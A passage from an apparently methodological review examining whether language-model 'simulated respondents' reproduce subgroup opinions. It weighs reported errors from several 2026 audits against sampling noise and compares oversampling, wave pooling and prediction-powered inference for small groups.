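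An older alternative multiplies the difference by the group's share of the population. This protects against noise in small groups mostly by giving them little weight. A 30-point disparity for 1% of people would score 0.003, which is lower than the 0.005 for a one-point disparity affecting half of all people.

Ferrara and colleagues instead test whether the difference could be zero. They count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a flat prior, simulates many plausible values of the underlying shares and checks whether the middle 95% of the resulting differences includes zero. Survey answers would often require the Bayesian test, because an answer that 10% of a group chooses reaches a count of 30 only with about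 300 respondents.

The information in a small group limits what any test can detect, and Ferrara and colleagues calculate those limits. If half of all people get an unfavourable decision, a group of 10 needs at least 9 unfavourable decisions before the test detects a disadvantage. If the overall rate is 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if every member is refused. At that rate, the chance of 35 refusals in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

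The same limit applies to language models. If a model estimates that 90% of a group agrees with a statement when everyone does, it takes about 35 respondents, all agreeing, to show that the estimate is too low. An evaluation could publish such limits next to its results, so that readers can tell which groups had too few respondents for the model to fail. The method tests one group at a time, so an auditor who applies it to many groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

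### Keeping only the differences a survey supports

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) applies several of these ideas in an audit of language models. The researchers gave models eight of a real person's survey answers, with or without the person's demographic profile, and asked them to predict that person's answers to other questions. The audit covers 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, and 1,513 US respondents and 27 questions, mostly on national identity, from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP). It tests eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, plus three commercial models on the Pew data only.

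Wang and colleagues check that the survey data can establish a difference between two groups before testing whether a model gets it right. They keep a pair of groups on a question only if the groups' answers differ by at least 5 points and the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero. That leaves 1,281 differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the ISSP. A model reproduces a difference if its answers meet the same standard in the same direction, reverses it if they meet the standard in the opposite direction, and misses it otherwise.

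Wang and colleagues then use an equivalence test to divide the missed differences into two kinds. If the 90% interval for the model's difference lies within ±5 points, a researcher relying on the model would conclude that the groups hold similar views. If the interval extends beyond that range, the researcher would only be unsure.

They compare the language models with a simple statistical model that receives the same information about each person but was also trained on other respondents' answers to the same question. The next table shows results with the demographic profile included.

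| | Median open model | Statistical model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences missed | 55% | 19% |
| Differences wrongly found to be under 5 points | about 30% | 8% |
| Typical size relative to the survey's difference, Pew | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Typical size relative to the survey's difference, ISSP | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Differences in circumstances reproduced, Pew | 76% | 92% |
| Differences in attitudes reproduced, Pew | 22% | 77% |

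The models correctly predict that rich people own more shares than poor people, but they are much worse at predicting how groups differ in their views of government and inequality. Catholics in the Pew sample were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, yet seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. Even if the sample contained only 40 atheists and 200 Catholics, a 34-point difference would be almost four standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

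Selecting differences this way tends to exaggerate them. Suppose two groups of 100 people truly differ by 10 points on an evenly split question. The survey's estimate passes the filter only if it reaches about 14 points, which happens in 29% of samples, and the estimates that pass average 18. A model that gave the true difference would then seem to recover only a little over half of the surveyed difference, so a ratio of 1 is not a realistic target in data like these. The exaggeration can't explain a figure of 0.21, though, because the statistical model is tested on the same selected differences and recovers between 0.55 and 0.74 of their size.

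The filter also tests each pair separately, so some of the differences it keeps may be due to chance. This is least likely for large differences, such as the gap between Catholics and atheists.

Wang and colleagues use a paired comparison to test whether the demographic profile helps. They redraw the respondents 10,000 times and use the same redraws for every model and version of the prompt, which removes much of the noise that the versions share. The profile significantly reduced the error in group differences for 7 of the 11 models on the Pew data and 8 of the 11 on the ISSP.

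Reproducing a known difference is weak evidence that a model understands the people in a group. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models one person's answers with a different person's profile. The models' predictions depended mostly on the demographic label. The median model still reproduced 36% of the Pew differences when the researchers grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt, compared with 12% when they grouped them by the respondents' actual profiles.

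The audit can cover only what its survey covers. The table shows how large an observed difference must be to pass the filter on an evenly split question, before any weighting.

| Respondents in the two groups | Smallest difference that passes |
| --- | --- |
| 500 and 500 | 6 points |
| 100 and 500 | 11 points |
| 50 and 500 | 15 points |
| 20 and 500 | 22 points |

The audit will therefore exclude most real differences involving a group of 20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out many small and intersectional groups, and suspect that models may flatten those groups' views even more. That is plausible, but they can't test it with their data.

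### Verasight's subgroup errors

Verasight has published some of the most widely quoted error figures for simulated respondents. The company sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulated respondents look unreliable. Whether its figures exceed sampling noise depends on how many people each one is based on.

For *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), the company wrote a persona for each of 1,500 real respondents and had language models answer as those people. The paper reports an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. A follow-up, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), gives the same study's subgroup error as more than 10 points, even on approval of Donald Trump. Both figures may be right, but for different questions or groups.

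The average errors of 8 and 10 points are both too large to be only noise if most of the subgroups had at least 100 respondents. The noise floor for an evenly split group of 100 is 4.0 points, or 5.6 if the single simulated answer per person adds an equal amount of noise. Subtracting the square of the larger floor from the square of each average, then taking the square root, leaves errors of about 6 and 8 points.

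The largest errors reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 points for a smaller group, according to FlowingData (2025), which quotes the study. The table gives the expected cell sizes in a sample of 1,500, with margins of error before weighting.

| Group's share of the sample | Expected respondents | Margin of error at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (roughly the Black share of adults) | 180 | ±7 points |
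| 3% | 45 | ±15 points |
| 1% | 15 | ±25 points |
| 0.5% | 7 or 8 | ±36 points |

Futurism reports that the AI greatly exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, and that finding is probably real. The 15-point error, among about 180 respondents, is twice the margin of error. It would remain significant with a design effect of 2, or if the simulated answers added as much noise as the survey, though only just with both.

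The 30-point error can't be interpreted without knowing how many respondents the group had. It exceeds the margin of error if the group had more than about 11 effective respondents, but groups that make up 1% of the population or less would often have fewer after weighting. A figure quoted because it is the largest of many is also likely to be too high. The 30-point error is therefore poor evidence that models are three or four times worse for small minorities than for everyone else.

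Verasight's later work uses more data. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the company's best simulated poll, which used 1,000 artificial people based on census records. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each of them was to give each possible answer to 16 political questions. The human reference data came from about 15,000 respondents pooled from ten surveys.

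The average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The report doesn't list the number of respondents in each party. In the worst case, where each question appeared in only one of the ten surveys and a party made up a third of the sample, each figure would be based on about 500 people. The noise floor would then be 1.8 points, or 2.5 with a design effect of 2, and all three party errors are far above both values.

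Raising the number of artificial people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the party errors stayed at around 11, so noise in the simulated answers is not the explanation either. The model made Democrats less left-leaning and Republicans less right-leaning than they are, and these errors partly cancel in the total.

The claim that the model is worse for Democrats than for Republicans is less secure. The gap is only 2.1 points, and with 500 respondents in each party, the difference between the two parties' errors has a standard error of 3.2 points on one question. Averaging over 16 questions reduces this noise, but the result also depends on which questions were asked. The overall error ranged from 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress to 12.8 on awareness of a US military strike in Venezuela. If the 16 questions were a random draw from similar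 ones, the 95% interval for the average error would run from about 4.9 to 8.2 points, mostly because the error varies so much between questions.

Morris and colleagues also estimate a "sampling floor" by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from the real data and measuring how far each sample's result is from the full result. The simulated poll came close to this floor on Trump approval and voting intentions, with errors of 2.1 and 1.8 points. This supports the claim that the simulation could roughly match a real poll of 1,000 people on those two questions. It doesn't show that the simulation is free of error, because a reference of 15,000 people has only about 0.3 points of sampling noise. The published floor applies to the whole population, so a party or racial group would need its own.

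### Pew's digital twins

In its own evaluation, published in September 2026, Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its panel members by giving a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, as Wang and colleagues describe, and had the twins complete new questionnaires. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that the results were poor overall and especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

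This is a claim that the model is worse for some groups than for others, so noise could create part of the gap if the groups differ in size. For example, the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a typical Pew survey, had 5,119 respondents. About 610 of them would be Black adults, with an effective sample size of around 340 if the design effect is the 1.8 found for Black Protestants. Their noise floor would be 2.2 points, compared with about 1 point for Republicans.

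Noise could therefore make a nearly perfect model look about a point worse for Black adults than for Republicans in a survey of that size. If the true errors are around ten points, noise adds almost nothing to either average. On a single question, Pew could reliably detect errors of about 8 points for Black adults. Noise is even less likely to explain the errors for Republicans, who are one of the largest groups in any national poll. It is less clear that models are generally worse for Republicans than for Democrats, because Verasight's simulated poll had a larger error for Democrats.

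Pew and the November audit seem to disagree about what models get wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers almost universal, whereas Wang and colleagues found that models make groups look too similar. Survey noise can't explain the disagreement, but how the answers were collected might. Pew took one answer from each twin, while the audit averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each option.

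Suppose a model gives each Democrat a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement and each Republican a 40% chance. Averaging the probabilities produces a gap of 20 points. If the model always returns the most likely answer, every Democrat agrees, every Republican disagrees, and the gap is 100 points. If the real gap is 50 points, the model understates it under the first method and exaggerates it under the second. A claim that a model stereotypes a group or erases its differences should therefore specify how the researcher collected the model's answers, as well as how many people were in the group.

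## Collecting enough human answers from small groups

A poll of 2,000 people includes about 40 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, far fewer than the 196 needed to reliably detect a ten-point error on one question. Researchers can interview more members of the group, combine several polls or use a much larger survey. They can also add AI-generated answers to the human ones, though this usually helps less.

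### Oversampling

Suppose a pollster can afford 2,000 interviews and assigns n₁ of them to the 2% group and n₂ to everyone else. The national result is 2% of the group's share plus 98% of everyone else's. If both are evenly split, its variance is

0.02² × 0.25/n₁ + 0.98² × 0.25/n₂

The table shows the precision for four allocations, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Interviews in the group | Interviews with everyone else | Group's standard error | National standard error | National effective sample size |
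| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1,960 | 7.9 | 1.12 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3.5 | 1.16 | 1,867 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1,663 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 1,041 |

If a national poll of 2,000 people interviews 200 members of a small group instead of 40, the standard error for that group falls by more than half. The pollster then gives each group member a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of about 1.09, so that the group still counts for 2% of the national result. This weighting reduces the precision of the national estimate by as much as removing 133 respondents would.

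The best row depends on the survey's purpose, and surveys often have to serve more than one (Kalton and Anderson, 1986). Oversampling also works for only a few groups at a time, because ten groups with 200 interviews each would use up the whole budget. *WP2 Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies* therefore recommends building oversampling into a survey's design when the number of groups of particular interest is small.

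Finding members of a small group is often the harder problem. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* calls this relatively straightforward if the sampling frame (the list from which the survey draws people) shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge if it doesn't. A standing panel that has recorded religion can invite more of its Muslim members. Without such records, researchers would have to screen about 10,000 people to find 200 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population.

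Screening more heavily where the group is concentrated saves some of that work. Suppose half the group lives in areas where it makes up 10% of residents, and the other half is spread thinly elsewhere, at about 1.1%. The most efficient design screens people in the first kind of area at three times the rate used elsewhere. About 6,000 contacts would then find 150 members in those areas and 50 elsewhere. Because the 50 need larger weights, the effective sample size is 150. Reaching that size without the extra screening would take 7,500 contacts, so the design saves a fifth of them.

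### Surveys of one community

A separate survey of one community can use interviewers who speak its languages and so reach people whom a poll in English and Spanish leaves out. But its sampling frame may also have gaps. Suppose a researcher recruits members of a religious minority through its congregations, which only 60% of members attend. If 70% of those who attend and 40% of the others agree with a statement, the true share is 58%, but the survey result would be 70%. More interviews through the same congregations would not reduce that 12-point error.

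Such a survey also makes groups harder to compare. If one group answered a community survey by phone and another answered a national poll online, part of the difference between their answers may come from the method. Researchers can roughly estimate how large that part is by repeating some of the national poll's questions in the community survey and comparing how members of the same group answered them in each.

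### Pooling several waves

Combining several waves of a survey adds respondents but mixes old opinions with new ones. Suppose a group's support for a policy rises by 3 points from each wave to the next. The average of the latest k waves, if they are equally large, is then 3(k − 1)/2 points below its support in the latest wave. The next table combines this bias with the sampling error for an evenly split group, assuming that each wave interviews different people.

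| Waves pooled | Bias | Typical total error, 50 members per wave | Typical total error, 1,000 members per wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 3.0 points | 5.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 6.0 points | 6.8 points | 6.0 points |

Pooling two waves gives a better result than using one as long as the group has fewer than about 555 effective respondents in each. With 50 members per wave, pooling two or three waves is clearly worthwhile despite the drift, but with 1,000, adding even a second wave makes the result worse.

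Pooling helps much less if the same people answer again. If 50 panel members answer a question twice and their two answers correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls only from 7.1 percentage points to 6.7.

Researchers can reduce the bias by first adjusting the older answers for the change in opinion among all respondents, which a large poll measures well. This works if the group's opinion moved with everyone else's, but could increase the error if it didn't.

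### The Cooperative Election Study

The Cooperative Election Study surveyed about 60,000 US adults in 2022, twelve times as many as the poll of 5,000 in the earlier example. If its sample matched the population's make-up, it would include about 680 Black women over 65, giving a standard error of 1.9 points before weighting. About 160 of them would have a bachelor's degree, giving a standard error of 4 points. But the sample would include only about 50 Asian people over 65 with an associate's degree.

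Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o-mini with this survey on 84 policy questions. They divided respondents into 20 groups by five levels of ideology, two genders and two racial categories, White and non-white. For each group and question, they tested two methods, having the model answer 20 times as an individual member and having it estimate the whole distribution of answers at once. Estimating the whole distribution was closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1.

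Survey noise hardly affects that figure. Even a group of 500 would have a noise floor of only about 0.015 on a typical four-option question, which would raise a distance of 0.090 by about 0.001. The distances were about 0.015 larger for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates. That is much more than noise would add, so the difference is probably real. Differences by race and gender were close to zero.

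The finding on race is limited because the non-white category combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other respondents, and a model's errors for these groups could cancel out. Gong and colleagues chose broad categories so that each group would be well sampled, but they call these categories far from sufficient. A survey of 60,000 people could support finer categories, at least for the larger racial groups.

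A large sample can also have the wrong mix of people within a group. Soler notes in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, a post on the study's site, that the 2024 wave had 5,157 blood donors. Men were 53% of the donors in the sample, but 46% of donors according to America's Blood Centers. The study's weights make the sample representative of the country and of each state, but not of blood donors.

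Soler pooled survey waves from 2016 to 2024 where the questions allowed it, and adjusted the weights for five groups until each matched outside figures on characteristics such as age, sex and race. The new weights raised the estimated Democratic vote share among federal employees from 48% to 57%, and the estimated share of military personnel who were conservative from 43% to 53%. Under the standard weights, a model that correctly estimated the Democratic share among federal employees at 57% would have looked nine points wrong.

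The adjustment depends on good outside figures, which don't exist for most intersectional subgroups. It also can't remove people who don't belong to the group. Soler suspects that men overreport behaviours such as giving blood, and giving men's answers less weight still leaves any false donors in the sample.

### Adding model answers to a small human sample

A researcher can collect thousands of model answers for the price of a few interviews, but their average converges on the model's average answer rather than the group's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share of "yes" answers is 40%, but the model answers "yes" 60% of the time. As the number of model answers grows, the confidence interval narrows around 60%, and from about 18 answers onwards it excludes 40%.

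One proposed way to choose the number of model answers is to test, on similar questions that have human data, how many can be used before intervals built from them miss the human results too often. That number is roughly how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. By a simpler calculation, a model with a typical error of 10 points is about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people, and one with an error of 5 points is about as accurate as a sample of 100. For a group with 20 respondents, a mediocre model could therefore be as good a guide as the survey. But checking this for a small group requires human answers from that group.

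Prediction-powered inference uses the human answers to correct the model's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a large set of N people whose characteristics are known but whose answers are not, and a small set of n people who have answered. The model predicts an answer f for everyone, and y is a human answer. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

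The first sum runs over the large set and the second over the human respondents. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of a group's 10,000 members agree with a statement. It predicts 58% for the 50 members who took the survey, but only 45% of them agreed. The model's prediction was 13 points too high for these respondents, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 60 − 13 = 47%.

The standard error is

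√( σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. More model predictions shrink only the second term. The first depends on n, and for an estimate about a subgroup, n is the number of human respondents in that subgroup. If researchers give the model the best possible weight and N is very large, the effective sample size is n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers within the group. For 50 respondents in an evenly split group:

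| Correlation within the group | Effective sample size | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 0.3 | 55 | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 67 | 6.1 points |
| 0.7 | 98 | 5.0 points |

If the model is given only the group's demographic label, it makes the same prediction for every member. The prediction then cancels out of the formula, leaving the plain average of the 50 human answers. The model can help only if it is given information that differs between members, such as their income or earlier answers.

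In practice, adding AI answers to human survey samples has brought small gains. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) added answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to samples from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. This reduced the expected squared error by only 1.5% with the same number of human respondents for each question. For 40 of the 133 questions, the best weight for the model's answers was zero.

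Using respondents from other groups for the correction increases the sample size, but it assumes that the model makes the same error in every group. If a model's estimate is ten points too high for the country but correct for a minority, the national correction makes the minority estimate ten points too low. Shrinking the corrected estimates towards each other has a similar drawback. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that this can lower the average error but make the confidence interval for any single estimate unreliable.

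The correction also does not repair a biased human sample. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample of chatbot ratings in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included. As they added more ratings, the estimates stayed biased and the confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often. Prediction-powered inference does not remove this bias, because the model's errors in the sample differ from its errors in the population.

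### Splitting a fixed budget

Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but using the same answers for both training and correction invalidates the result. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both uses with four language models by estimating average calorie intake from a US health survey and average answers to two questions from Pew's panel.

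Without correction, the average error of the four ways of simulating answers ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. After a correction based on 100 human respondents, it was between 3% and 5%. Most of that improvement comes from the human answers, whose plain average would also be unbiased. The gain in effective sample size is a better measure of what the models added. It ranged from 1% to 14%, so at best 100 respondents became as informative as 114. These results used a small weight for the model's answers, chosen to minimise the variance. Giving the model's answers full weight made every estimate less precise than the human answers alone.

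Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human responses from the health survey between training and correction. The error was lowest with 20% for training and 80% for correction. It averaged 1.2% when at most 20% of the responses went to training and 3.0% when 60% or more did. They describe the split as directional guidance rather than a universal rule.

Larger training shares brought slightly larger gains in effective sample size, of about 1% on average. These gains are presumably relative to the respondents kept for correction. If so, a researcher who trains on 800 of 1,000 people gets an estimate about as precise as averaging the answers of slightly more than 200 people, which is far less precise than averaging all 1,000. Training makes more sense if the model will also answer many other questions.

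In the health survey, a correction based on the whole population reduced the error for six of the seven groups tested but increased it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. For men, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7%.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead divide human respondents between questions. If question q has importance w, cost c per answer and variance A that remains after using the model, its share of the respondents should be proportional to

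√(wA/c)

They used earlier surveys to predict A from each question's wording. Moving respondents to the questions where the model helped least reduced the squared error by a further 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5% from using the model's answers alone.

The same rule applies to groups. When the goal is to estimate the national figure, a group that makes up 2% of the population has an importance of 0.02², so it gets about 2% of the interviews. If the group's own result matters as much as the result for everyone else, it gets half the interviews. If its members cost nine times as much to find and interview, its number of interviews relative to everyone else's falls to a third of what it would otherwise be.

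### Why there is no universal minimum

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, decline to give one number of human respondents that is always enough. They argue that more respondents allow a researcher to fit more flexible models, but don't remove the assumptions that a correction relies on. Their method needs a record of everyone the survey invited, including those who never answered. It also needs the people who answered to resemble those who didn't but have the same recorded characteristics.

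They tested what happens when that second condition fails. In simulations where people's decision to respond depended on their answer, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. When they hid real answers from a US election survey in the same way, average ratings of the two parties were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points on a 100-point scale.

A researcher can still calculate a minimum for a particular claim, as in the previous section, but it shouldn't become a general standard.

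### Checks that need no large reference survey

Some errors are visible in a model's answers alone. If those answers put agreement with a statement at 40% among men and 60% among women, the model's figure for all adults should lie between the two. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) tested for this in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* by asking models to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as a man, a woman or an average person.

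Testing six models on four divisive topics, with four ways of asking for the average opinion, gave 96 combinations. Only 12 had averages that fell between the answers for men and women often enough to be compatible with an 80% success rate. Nineteen passed a stricter test, which required that one fixed mix of men and women could explain the averages on every claim in a topic.

Noise in the model's answers may explain some of the failures. If a model gave men, women and the average person the same distribution of ratings, the average person's mean would fall between the men's and women's means only about a third of the time. The newer models in the study tended to understate gender differences, which makes this explanation more likely.

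A failed test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on a small set of human ratings showed no significant error in gender differences on any topic but did poorly on the test of averages. The error may have been in how it represented an average person.

Passing a consistency check proves even less, because a model that is 20 points too high for men, women and the country as a whole is perfectly consistent. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either. Tigre and Souto compared three models' estimates of how warmly Democrats, independents and Republicans felt about the Democratic Party. All three ranked the groups correctly, but their estimates of Democrats' rating were 55, 84 and 90, while real Democrats gave 73. Tigre and Souto conclude that checks without human data can rule a model out but never establish that it is trustworthy.

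A researcher could check a model's consistency by weighting its answers for each group by census share and comparing the total with its national answer. This check is weakest for small groups. If the model is 30 points wrong about a 2% group, the total changes by only 0.6 points, which is too little to notice.
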